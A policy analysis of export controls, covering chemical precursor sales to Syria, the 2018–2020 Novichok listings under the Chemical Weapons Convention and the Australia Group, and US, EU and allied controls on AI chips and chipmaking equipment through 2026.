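The German economics ministry's figures, which Anthony reproduces, add up to about 200 tonnes of hydrogen fluoride licensed between 1998 and 2010. He points out that Germany's sales of the chemical to Syria over the whole period were worth less than 1 per cent of what the German industry earns from it in a year. That explains how the sales could look minor, but it doesn't show how much they mattered to Syria. Hydrogen fluoride was among the industrial chemicals from Syria's stocks that Britain agreed to destroy in 2014, and no government has said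 publicly where Syria got it.

The British licences were for much smaller amounts but caused a bigger political row. In a debate recorded in Hansard's *Arms Exports and Arms Control* (2013), Sir John Stanley, who chaired the committees that scrutinise arms exports, counted seven licences under two successive governments. Officials issued five of them between July 2004 and May 2010, according to HuffPost UK's *'Sarin Ingredient' Sold To Syria By UK Firms Should Be Investigated*. The Irish Times' *UK approved several chemical exports to Syria* reported that these covered more than 4,000 kilograms of sodium fluoride. The last two, in January 2012, were for sodium fluoride and potassium fluoride.

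Both fluorides were on the Group's list, according to The Conversation's *Chemical weapons and trade*, though neither is in the CWC's schedules. British officials had to consider the sales because of this listing, and they approved them. According to the UK government's *Statement on exports to Syria* (2013), the exporter and the buyer had shown in 2012 that the chemicals were for finishing aluminium used in showers and window frames. Officials thought the quantities fitted that use. Anthony reports that they knew of nothing linking the buyer to chemical weapons, so they did not refer the decision to ministers.

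But the CIA's Iraq Survey Group had earlier named one of the Syrian buyers as a front company through which Iraq bought aluminium for its nuclear programme. The minister responsible later said he was not certain that officials had considered this. Past secret procurement is one of the factors in the Australia Group's guidelines, and this example was in a published report.

Syria itself was also a reason for caution, since by January 2012 it was in violent turmoil and under EU sanctions. Anthony attributes the approvals partly to European law, which named low-risk destinations but no high-risk ones. Officials assessed Syrian orders case by case, under the same rules as orders from any other country not on the low-risk list. He suggests drawing up special lists for a few countries of concern. That would probably catch more dangerous sales, but it would also give the Group's critics a clear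 example of the discrimination they complain about.

In June 2012 the Group's participants announced that Syria had active chemical and biological weapons programmes and was using front companies in third countries to get listed items. They asked all countries to scrutinise exports to Syria particularly closely. An EU ban on supplying Syria with listed dual-use chemicals took effect on 17 June, and The Independent's *Revealed* dates Britain's revocation of the two licences to 30 July. The licences ended because the sanctions had changed, not because officials had reassessed the buyer and decided they had been wrong, so the British government was too generous in citing the revocation as proof that its system worked.

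In September 2013 ministers said that nothing had left Britain under the 2012 licences. Stanley replied that a letter from the business secretary, Vince Cable, had made it clear five months earlier that some of the chemicals had already been shipped, according to UK Parliament's *Export licences for chemicals to Syria* (2013). The customs service then confirmed that nothing had been delivered, and another minister repeated this in a written answer in November 2014, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Chemicals* (2014). The official evidence now favours the government's version, but Cable's letter leaves some doubt about how well the government was tracking the goods.

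Stanley's committees concluded in 2014 that granting the two licences had been "irresponsible". They called the government's claim that it had no grounds to refuse them "grossly inaccurate", according to *UK government approved supply of lethal chemicals to Syria*. Their criticism concerns the risk officials took, since nobody has shown that British fluorides from any of the seven licences went into a weapon. Stanley also argued for refusing licences more often, because a government can revoke a licence but can do little about goods that have already left. In 2012 the sanctions happened to come before the shipment.

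Outsiders cannot fully check the committees' judgement or the government's defence. Cable gave the committees the names of the Syrian buyers but offered the names of the British exporters only in confidence, with any evidence to be heard in closed session. Stanley objected that this would defeat the purpose of an open inquiry.

### Exporters who did not apply

In July 2013 the EU began requiring licences for exports to Syria of some chemicals that were not on the Group's list. One was isopropanol, or rubbing alcohol, which is used in disinfectants and paint removers but can also serve as a precursor. WorldECR's *Belgian companies prosecuted for unlicensed chemical exports to Syria* (2018) describes the requirement as a ban, but Anthony makes clear that exporters could still apply for a licence.

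Three Flemish companies did not apply: the chemical wholesaler AAE Chemie Trading, and Anex Customs and Danmar Logistics, which handled its paperwork and transport. According to the court summons, reported by RNZ (2018), they exported 96 tonnes of isopropanol to Syria between 2014 and 2016. Press reports also give a figure of 168 tonnes, which comes from the Belgian weekly Knack and includes shipments to Lebanon, according to Middle East Eye's *Belgian firms face prosecution selling Assad nerve gas precursor*.

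The companies said they had acted in good faith and had not known that the 2013 sanctions required a licence. They also claimed that customs officials knew about the exports. If so, customs officers had seen isopropanol leaving for Syria and had failed to check it against the EU's list. Imhausen had hidden its sales to Libya, but a licensing office can also be unaware of a sale because the exporter missed a change in the rules. Exporters are more likely to miss a rule that covers a common solvent and applies to only one country.

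An Antwerp court convicted all three companies and two managers in February 2019, according to Duane Morris' *Belgium* (2019), a law firm's summary. The court suspended most of the total fines, leaving AAE to pay €50,000 of €346,443, Anex €100,000 of €500,000, and Danmar €50,000 of €75,000. AAE's manager received a suspended sentence of four months, and a manager of the other two companies received 12 months in prison. Bellingcat's *Belgium Illegally Shipped 96 Tonnes of Sarin Precursor to Syria* (2018) notes that Anex had gone bankrupt in 2017, so it may never have paid. The case was about missing licences, so prosecutors did not have to show what happened to the isopropanol in Syria.

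Syria had joined the CWC by the time of these shipments, so critics of export controls could have called the EU's special list a breach of Article XI. Syria would have been a weak example for them to use less than a year after the Damascus attack.

### What the stockpile says about cost and delay

Participants usually claim that export controls make chemical weapons slower and more expensive to acquire. Syria's 1,300-tonne arsenal shows that a country can still acquire one this large despite delays and higher costs. The arsenal's size alone does not show that the controls had no effect, because their effect depends on when Syria bought its materials.

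The three largest shipments Hague listed probably came to around a thousand tonnes or more, so one country's exports over four years were of roughly the same order as everything Syria declared in 2013. The two totals do not cover exactly the same chemicals, and Syria must have used some of what it bought. The later controls could have prevented little if Syria obtained most of its supplies in the early and mid-1980s, but they failed more seriously if it bought most of them afterwards. Syria's confidential declaration may show when it bought them.

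Syria's use of front companies in third countries is some evidence that export controls raised its costs, since a government that can buy openly does not need to pay middlemen. However, nobody has published the prices, and the German licences show that Syrian firms could still buy many listed chemicals openly by giving a plausible civilian use. There is even less evidence on whether the controls delayed Syria's weapons, because no public source shows when Syria wanted them to be ready.

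Delaying a weapons programme is most useful if something else stops it in the meantime. Defeat in a war stopped Iraq's programme. The CWC should have stopped Syria's, but Syria did not join until 16 years after the treaty entered into force. Export controls that suppliers adopt as a stopgap may therefore have to last much longer than the treaty negotiations, because the buyers they target are the least likely to sign.

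Nobody can know what Syria would have built without the controls. It might have had a larger arsenal, or the same one sooner and for less money. The public evidence is also lopsided, because parliaments and courts exposed the approved and unlicensed sales, while any dangerous Syrian orders that British or German officials refused are mostly missing from it.

Joining the CWC obliged Syria to declare its stocks and production sites, admit inspectors and give up its chemicals for destruction. The Australia Group could not require any of this, and export controls cannot recover precursors that Syria already has. Britain alone took in 150 tonnes of precursors and 50 tonnes of other industrial chemicals to destroy. But the treaty did not end chemical attacks in Syria. The Australia Group (2017) cited a finding by OPCW and UN investigators that Syrian forces were responsible for several attacks,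 and the OPCW's confirmation that sarin had been used at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Suppliers therefore still had good reason to check Syrian orders after Syria joined the treaty.

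## The Novichok agents: the treaty and the Group on the same problem, 2018 to 2020

On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia with a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived. A second exposure on 30 June, in nearby Amesbury, led to the death of Dawn Sturgess. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. The poison was one of the Novichok agents, which the Soviet Union had developed during the Cold War, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*.

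The CWC's schedules did not name the Novichok agents, and the Australia Group's list lacked 24 chemicals that participants later identified as precursors for them. In 1985 the Group could start before the treaty because governments were still negotiating it, but by 2018 the treaty had been in force for 21 years. The treaty's parties and the Group's participants had much the same gap to fill, so the speed of their responses can be compared directly.

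### What a listing could add

Using a Novichok as a weapon was already illegal, because the CWC's ban does not depend on its schedules. According to a note in the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019), the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

ASNO, the office that carries out the treaty in Australia, explains in *Amendment of the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997* that the agents were listed to bring them under verification. Before the change, a defence laboratory could make a small amount of an agent to test gas masks without following the rules for Schedule 1. Afterwards, its government had to declare the work and admit inspectors.

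The Group's participants were in a similar position. The catch-all control already covered unlisted precursors, but only if the authorities or the exporter had reason for concern about the buyer.

### Changing the schedules without ratification

An ordinary amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is very hard to pass. Under Article XV, a third of the parties must first support holding a special conference. A majority of all parties must then vote for the amendment, and none may vote against it. Every state that voted in favour must ratify it before it takes effect for anyone.

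The drafters wrote a simpler procedure for administrative and technical changes to the treaty's annexes, and they required all changes to the schedules to go through it:

1. A party sends its proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who has 60 days to evaluate the consequences.
2. The Executive Council, which has 41 member states, recommends adoption or rejection within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
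3. The parties have 90 days to object to the recommendation. If none does, it stands.
4. If any party objects, the Conference of the States Parties decides at its next session.
5. An approved change normally enters into force for all parties 180 days after the Director-General notifies them of it.

The first two periods overlap, so an uncontested change can take effect about a year after a party proposes it. An objection causes delay but is not a veto, because if the Conference cannot reach consensus, two-thirds of the parties present and voting can adopt the change.

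Parties cannot use the simpler procedure to change the articles of the treaty or some of the more sensitive parts of the annexes, such as the definitions that apply only to challenge inspections.

### The treaty's timetable

On 16 October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands, all participants in the Australia Group, jointly proposed adding two families of chemicals to Schedule 1. The Executive Council recommended the proposal 90 days later, on 14 January 2019, according to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019).

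Russia submitted its own proposal, covering five families of chemicals, on 29 November 2018. Both proposals covered the Salisbury poison, according to the CWC Coalition's *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019), a series of daily reports by Richard Guthrie. Many governments accepted Russia's first four families but doubted that the fifth met the criteria for Schedule 1. The Council voted on the Russian proposal on 25 February 2019 and did not adopt it.

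On 9 April, Russia objected to the Council's decision on the joint proposal, and Burundi objected to the Council's decision on the Russian proposal. Both proposals therefore went to the Conference, which would not meet until November. Meanwhile, the four proposing states consulted one another, with OPCW staff taking part. On 24 September, Russia submitted a modified text that took the earlier criticism into account, according to OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019).

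The Conference adopted both proposals together by consensus on 27 November 2019. No delegation asked to speak, and Guthrie reports that the formal proceedings took a few seconds and ended in applause. He thought few people would have predicted this a year earlier. The parties were still divided over a June 2018 decision to let the OPCW identify who had used chemical weapons.

The Director-General confirmed in OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) that parties did not have to ratify the change. He notified them of it on 10 December 2019, and Schedule 1 gained four entries on 7 June 2020. Three cover Novichok agents, and the fourth, which Russia had proposed, covers a group of toxic carbamates.

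Canada was one of the states that proposed the change, but it seems to have been slow to complete it in national law. Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021) says the change entered into force for Canada on 5 February 2021, eight months after the OPCW's date. The treaty sets one date for all parties, so the later date may reflect a step in Canadian procedure.

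### The Group's timetable

The Group's participants took up the subject earlier, at their plenary in June 2018, three months after the attack. They agreed that they needed a general discussion of Novichok agents and their precursors "as more technical information became available" (Australia Group, 2018), and they planned to consider listing them at a meeting before the next plenary. At the same plenary, they did amend another list, a special control list for Syria.

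A year later the participants still had not reached a decision. The Australia Group (2019) reported "substantial discussion" of the precursors at the June 2019 plenary and called the subject a priority for the coming year. At their next meeting, in Bratislava on 5 and 6 February 2020, the participants provisionally accepted the additions, subject to a silence procedure with a deadline of 28 February for objections. The Australia Group (2020) announced the decision on the day of the deadline.

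The participants added 24 precursors, now numbers 66 to 89 on their list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of the February 2020 Australia Group Intersessional Decisions* (2020) put them into United States law on 17 June 2020, less than four months after the decision. The rule also covers mixtures that contain at least 30 per cent of one of these chemicals by weight. Some related technology and software came under control at the same time, because the existing entries for them refer to the list of precursors.

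The Bureau expected no more than 25 extra licence applications a year from the whole rule, which also covered a coronavirus and a type of biological equipment. Trade in these precursors must therefore be small, at least from the United States. Fear of burdening a large market had kept the chemical raised by the Netherlands in 2008 off the list, but it is very unlikely to have delayed participants this time.

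Participants have since added 1,1,3,3-tetraethylguanidine, which is number 91 on the Australia Group's October 2025 list. The list gives the chemical's name and registry number but no reason for controlling it.

### Which was faster

| | Treaty | Group |
|---|---|---|
| First step on record | 16 October 2018 (joint proposal) | 8 June 2018 (statement on the first discussion) |
| Decision | 27 November 2019 | 28 February 2020 |
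| Legal effect | 7 June 2020 (all parties) | 17 June 2020 (United States) |
| First step to decision | 407 days | 630 days |
| Decision to legal effect | 193 days | 110 days |
| Salisbury attack to decision | 633 days | 726 days |
| Salisbury attack to legal effect | 826 days | 836 days |

The treaty's parties decided 93 days before the Group. Counting from the first recorded step exaggerates their lead, because that count compares a formal proposal under the treaty with an early discussion in the Group. Counting from the attack is fairer, since the Group's public statements do not show when anyone proposed particular precursors. The United States then made up most of the difference by changing its law quickly, but other participants had to make their own changes and may have taken longer.

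The Group may have been slower partly by choice, and might have moved sooner if there had been no treaty to update. Officials can choose precursors more easily once they know which agents they are trying to prevent, and the Conference settled which agents in November 2019. The participants provisionally agreed on their additions ten weeks later, and their chair said that the new listing "follows and complements" the treaty decision. Three participants had also written the joint proposal, so those governments, and perhaps the same experts, were working on both lists.

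Even so, the Group's head start in the 1980s supports only limited conclusions. Negotiating the CWC took far longer than setting up the Group, but once the treaty existed, its parties needed only 600 days to propose a change to its schedules, settle a dispute over it and bring it into force for 193 states. This was possible because the drafters had separated the lists from the articles and written a rule for changing the lists without ratification. Without such a rule, each state might have had to ratify the change in its own time, and some never would have.

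However, one case is weak evidence for a general rule. The 2019 decisions were the first to add toxic chemicals to the schedules, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Canada welcomes ban of Novichoks under Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), and they came 22 years after the treaty entered into force. Few people had a commercial reason to resist them. In Australia, for example, ASNO found no current or past interest in producing, processing or using the chemicals. A proposal to add a common industrial chemical would have met more opposition.

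Counting from March 2018 also makes both the treaty and the Group look faster than they were, because it leaves out the longest delay, the time governments took to decide to begin. The Soviet Union had developed these agents decades earlier, but governments added them to the treaty's schedules, and their precursors to the Group's list, only after somebody had used one in an English city.

### What each list covers

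The two updates covered different stages in making a weapon. The Conference added finished toxic chemicals to Schedule 1 and left the schedule's section on precursors unchanged. The Group's participants added only precursors, although in 2018 they had also considered listing the agents themselves.

The change to Schedule 1 applies to work inside a country as well as to transfers, whereas the Group's additions affect only exports. The Group's controls can work earlier, though, because a licensing officer may be able to stop the sale of an ingredient before there is an undeclared nerve agent for an inspector to find. The officer also has to consider orders from countries in good standing under the CWC. Those countries would repeat their complaint about Article XI, since the Conference had just reviewed the schedules and added no precursors.

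Three of the four new treaty entries cover whole families of related chemicals without naming each one, while the Group added 24 individual chemicals. A customs officer can check a named chemical more easily than a family, but participants have to rely on the catch-all control for any chemical the Group has not listed.

Neither list can do much about agents that a government has already made in secret, because the government will not declare them and no longer needs to import the ingredients. McLeish's *Use of novichok agents* discusses another alleged poisoning with an agent of this class, that of the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny in 2020.

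### Russia inside the treaty and outside the Group

As a party to the treaty, Russia could object to the joint proposal, and its objection delayed the change by about eight months. If no party had objected by mid-April 2019, the change would have been approved automatically and could have entered into force that October.

But Russia could not have blocked the proposal permanently. The day after the Conference updated Schedule 1, it adopted the OPCW's budget by 106 votes to 19, with Russia voting against. The supporters of the joint proposal could probably have won a similar vote. They chose to work on Russia's text as well, and got a decision that Russia supported.

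Getting Russia's agreement was probably worth the delay. A majority vote would have bound Russia just as firmly in law, but Russia already disputed the June 2018 decision on identifying attackers, which parties had adopted by a vote. It could not easily dispute a change it had helped to write. As a result, Russia, which inherited the Soviet chemical weapons programme, accepted a duty to declare any permitted work on these agents.

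Russia had no say in the Group's decision because it is not a participant. It takes part in all the other export control regimes, and Brockmann finds that these have become increasingly bogged down since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. If Russia had been a participant in February 2020, its objection under the silence procedure would have stopped the additions. A single objector can therefore block a change more easily in the Group than under the treaty's rule for changing the schedules. The Group relies on admitting only governments that are likely to agree, but in this case they still took longer than the treaty's parties.

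Russia's absence from the Group also limits what the additions can achieve. A Russian company that exports one of the 24 precursors is subject to Russian law and the CWC's general duties, but Russia has not promised the Group that it will require a licence. If Britain was right about who carried out the Salisbury attack, licensing in participating countries would probably not have affected it, because Russia has a large chemical industry and the Soviet Union had developed the agents without the Group's suppliers. The new controls are more likely to hinder another state or a terrorist group that wants to copy the agents and must buy the ingredients abroad.

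## Export controls on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

Shared controls on AI chips would normally go through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods such as electronics. Unlike the Australia Group, Wassenaar includes Russia, and since 2022 controls on AI chips have come instead from the United States and a few allied governments.

AI developers train their most capable models on thousands of specialised chips working together in data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why governments try to regulate AI through these chips: large training runs need buildings and electricity that are hard to hide, sellers can withhold the chips, and officials can measure computing power. Supply is also much more concentrated than it was for chemical precursors. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips, and TSMC in Taiwan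 manufactures them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns.

### The American rules of 2022 and 2023

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced licensing requirements for sending the most powerful AI chips to China, and for equipment to make advanced chips there. A chip needed a licence if it exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia then designed two chips for China, the A800 and the H800, which computed about as fast as its best products but exchanged data slowly enough to be sold without a licence.

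BIS closed this gap a year later. Its rules of 17 October 2023 dropped the test for connection speed and added one for performance density, which is explained below. They kept the strict licensing requirements for the whole of China, according to National Law Review (2023). In a later notice, BIS described the aim as restricting China's ability to buy advanced chips or to make those "critical for military advantage". National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that the 2023 rules also covered sales in other countries to companies headquartered in China or Macau. A Chinese firm therefore could not avoid the licence by ordering through a subsidiary in Singapore.

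BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) extended American export controls to more equipment made abroad and to the fast memory that AI chips need. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required factories that make chips to other companies' designs to presume that an order for certain advanced chips was for controlled AI chips unless they could show otherwise.

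### Dutch and Japanese controls on equipment

American controls on chipmaking equipment would have achieved much less if the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron had taken over the orders. After talks with Washington, Japan began to require licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands followed in September with licences for its more advanced deep ultraviolet lithography machines, which are a generation older than the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines it had never let ASML ship to China. The Dutch government used a national measure because the EU's common list did not cover the older machines.

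Neither country's rules named China, although they were widely understood to be aimed at it. They covered equipment, while the American rules also covered finished chips. They also left a lot of trade unrestricted. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, ASML has told investors to expect about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

### The tiers of January 2025

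In January 2025, days before President Joe Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have set up worldwide licensing for AI chips, sorted countries into three tiers, and added controls on some model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Eighteen allies in the top tier would have been able to buy chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes were in the bottom tier. The rest of the world was in the middle tier, which would have had limits on how much computing power it could import. This tier included India, Mexico and 17 of the EU's 27 members, although all of them participate in the Australia Group.

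BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, mentions protests from industry and American partners and allies. It also describes a long period of confusion afterwards, because the rule had restated some earlier guidance and companies did not know how much of that guidance still applied. BIS did not formally remove the rule until November 2026.

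### Sales of the H20 and H200 to China

Nvidia had designed another chip for China, the H20, to stay below the limits set in October 2023. In April 2025 the US government told the company that it needed a licence to export the H20 there. In July the government said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay it 15 per cent of the revenue from the sales. By then the Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

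In December 2025 President Donald Trump said Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) describes the rule that followed in January 2026. BIS replaced its presumption that it would refuse such sales with case-by-case review. Exports to China could not exceed half the quantity shipped to US customers for use in the United States, and a US laboratory had to test the chips first. The government also charged a 25 per cent tariff on eligible chips that passed through the United States on their way to China.

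In an unusual disclosure on 19 November 2026, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used his legal powers to publish BIS licensing records for AI chips made by Nvidia and its American competitor AMD. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals covered December 2025 to May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, as reported in The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). All three companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with alleged links to China's military.

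Even these totals do not give a refusal rate, because the chips without approval may include applications that BIS had not yet decided.

None of the approved chips had shipped by May, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. In July the head of BIS told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Chinese government also required import permission. In August it let in some chips for ByteDance and Tencent, but most of the chips the US had approved for each company had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report cited by Financial Express.

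Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the three months to 25 October. On 17 November the company announced that it was no longer shipping these chips to China and gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The US government has never allowed Nvidia to sell China its Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper.

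### The position in December 2026

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been renting them remotely in data centres abroad. BIS (2026) issued the newest American rule to stop companies from getting round the restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". The rule took effect on 19 November 2026.

Exporters now need a licence to send controlled chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also applies after delivery, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). For example, a data centre in Malaysia must get permission before it starts renting its existing chips to a Chinese developer on that scale. Centres that already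 do so have 90 days to obtain a licence.

Like the Australia Group's catch-all control, this rule depends on what the exporter knows. But BIS makes it harder to claim ignorance by expecting exporters to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership. If the centre will not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve that before shipping. BIS also claims that its October 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals, but Morrison Foerster considers the agency's claims about earlier deals contestable.

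BIS now requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. It already required them for about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Companies headquartered in the United States can still receive chips in the five countries without a licence if the exporter files monthly reports.

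Congress may soon go further. In early December, its leaders agreed to attach three chip bills, none of them yet law, to the annual defence act, which has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Eastland. Lau and colleagues, writing a few days earlier, describe the ban as permanent, so the text may have changed or one account may be wrong. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location of advanced chips sent abroad or monitor the buyer's stock. Under the Match Act, American officials would negotiate with allies over chipmaking equipment for a set period and then impose their own controls on foreign companies.

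According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, the Commerce Department can currently allow or block chip exports without asking Congress, and the first bill's sponsors want to make it harder for a later administration to relax the rules.

### How the performance threshold works

Regulators need a number that separates an AI chip from a laptop processor, much as the Australia Group sorts fermenters by volume. Total processing performance (TPP) is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip can typically do twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying by bit length gives about the same result for both. If the results differ, the highest one counts.

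Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. Only silicon with the three-dimensional transistors used in modern chips counts towards this area.

According to the National Law Review, the EU list that took effect on 20 November 2026 requires an export licence for chips with a TPP of at least 6,000. It also requires one for chips designed for data centres that have a TPP between 1,600 and 6,000 and a density of at least 5.92. The table applies these tests to two Nvidia chips, using the company's published figures.

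| | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second, in trillions | 312 | 989 |
| TPP (operations × 16) | 4,992 | 15,824 |
| Silicon area, in square millimetres | 826 | 814 |
| Performance density (TPP ÷ area) | 6.04 | 19.4 |
| EU band | 1,600 to 6,000, dense enough to need a licence | At least 6,000 |

The A100 was below the EU's only threshold until November 2026. It now needs a licence because its density is just above the new limit. The United States has restricted exports of the chip to China since October 2022. The EU took the figures of 1,600 and 5.92 from the American rules of October 2023, three years after the United States introduced them.

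Without the density test, a manufacturer could get around the first threshold by selling several small, efficient chips, each below 6,000, in place of one large one. The limitation to data-centre chips exempts most gaming hardware, some of which is as fast and as dense as the A100.

Nvidia's H20 shows how a company can design a chip around such thresholds. Its commonly reported speed of 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second gives it a TPP of 2,368. Because it uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100, its density is only about 2.9, and it does not need a licence under either EU band. TPP also leaves out memory, which is one of the H20's strengths and matters a great deal for running a trained AI model.

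The H200 has the same computing speed as the H100, so its TPP is more than two and a half times the EU's upper threshold. In 2026 the United States was approving sales of this chip to China, although its TPP was well above the level at which the EU had just begun to require licences.

These thresholds apply to a single chip, but a buyer can combine many weaker ones. The American rule on remote access instead limits the total TPP of all the chips that a data centre makes available to the companies concerned. The limit is 12,000,000, which equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The H100 figures in the table give 758.

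### Why chips have no Australia Group

The Wassenaar Arrangement already had control lists for electronics and computers, and most of the relevant supplier states belong to it. But any participant can block an addition to them. In January 2024 the European Commission cited reports that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies there. Wassenaar's discussions are confidential, so outsiders cannot check which proposals Russia rejected or why.

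The Commission can add items to the EU list only if member states have committed internationally to controlling them, so member states accepted commitments that did not depend on a Wassenaar decision. On 23 May 2025 they confirmed the first set, which covered quantum computers and chips with a TPP of at least 6,000, among other items. The second set, which followed on 15 April 2026, added the lower band for chips and more chipmaking equipment, including tools for inspecting the masks used in EUV lithography.

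The first set was in the EU list published less than six months after the commitments, and the second took effect in just over seven months. The EU numbered these entries in a separate 500 series to distinguish them from those the export control groups have agreed. The introduction to the European Commission's *EU list of dual use items (Annex 1)* (2025) nevertheless describes the list as implementing "internationally agreed dual-use controls".

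The Brussels Times, reporting the Commission's announcement, places the extra commitments within the Wassenaar Arrangement, while the National Law Review places them outside its consensus decisions. Both can be right if Wassenaar members promised to control items on which the whole group had not agreed. Russia gained little from any veto it used, because EU sanctions generally prohibit exporting anything on the dual-use list to Russia, so each new entry extends that ban.

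Some states outside the EU have adopted similar controls on related technology. Britain added quantum computers and some advanced chip technology to its control list in April 2024. The United States controlled a similar set of items that September, and waived its licence requirement for destinations with equivalent rules. Neither measure covered AI chips. Norway copies the EU list after each update, so it should eventually have both bands. It is less clear whether any other supplier has adopted the EU's exact thresholds for AI chips, partly because states can coordinate privately and then publish separate national lists.

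Governments could avoid the veto by founding a new group without Russia, as the Australia Group's first participants did in 1985. They have not done so, perhaps partly because the United States needs less help with chips than it did with chemicals. Under its foreign direct product rule, the US government claims authority over chips made abroad with certain American technology or software. The rule covers nearly all advanced chips, including those TSMC makes in Taiwan. To control most of the chipmaking equipment that American companies do not make, Washington had to persuade only two main governments.

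The suppliers also disagree about what the controls are for. Australia Group participants all reject chemical and biological weapons, and treaties ban them. No treaty prohibits a country from training a powerful AI model, and the American rules are openly meant to hold back China's capabilities. Wassenaar's founding document states that the arrangement will not be directed against any state or group of states, so it would be poorly suited to such a policy even if Russia were not a member. Some allied governments share the American concern about China's military, but they also have companies that earn a lot of money in China.

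American policy has also changed too often for other governments to align with it easily. Between January 2025 and November 2026 the United States announced a worldwide system of country tiers and abandoned it, restricted exports of the H20 and then allowed them, and approved sales of the far more powerful H200. A government that had promised not to undercut American refusals would have had to keep revising its own policy.

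Without a group, suppliers of chips and equipment have no list that all of them apply, no shared record of refusals and no duty to consult before approving a sale that another supplier has refused. Under Wassenaar's weaker rule, a participant that approves such a sale informs the others afterwards.

### Chips that reached Chinese companies anyway

Restricted chips have entered China illegally, probably in substantial numbers, but nobody knows how many. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

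Ansari explains why the number is so uncertain. Export controls depend on a government being able to check how a buyer uses the chips after the sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop restricted buyers from renting computing power. The controls don't provide any of these abilities. Officials who license chemical exports face the same problem, but a chip keeps working for years and can change hands several times.

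Enforcement can be slow, as in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and large Nvidia customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. According to Lau and colleagues, who cite The New York Times, Commerce Department agents had investigated Megaspeed for months before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department added the company to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, on 23 November 2026. Twenty-five days earlier, the newspaper had reported that American intelligence considered a former Megaspeed executive with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive to be a Chinese intelligence asset. The department maintains that it followed proper procedure.

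Renting may have provided more computing power than smuggling. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips after the American controls began. The Institute for Progress, another American think tank, expects remote access to supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (Singh 2026, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). These projections predate any effect of the new rule, and they imply that Chinese companies still get most of their computing power from chips inside the country.

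Singh also reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a social media post that four Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. There is no official confirmation. Even if the claim is true, the companies may have rented the chips abroad rather than bringing them into China.

### China's own chips and models

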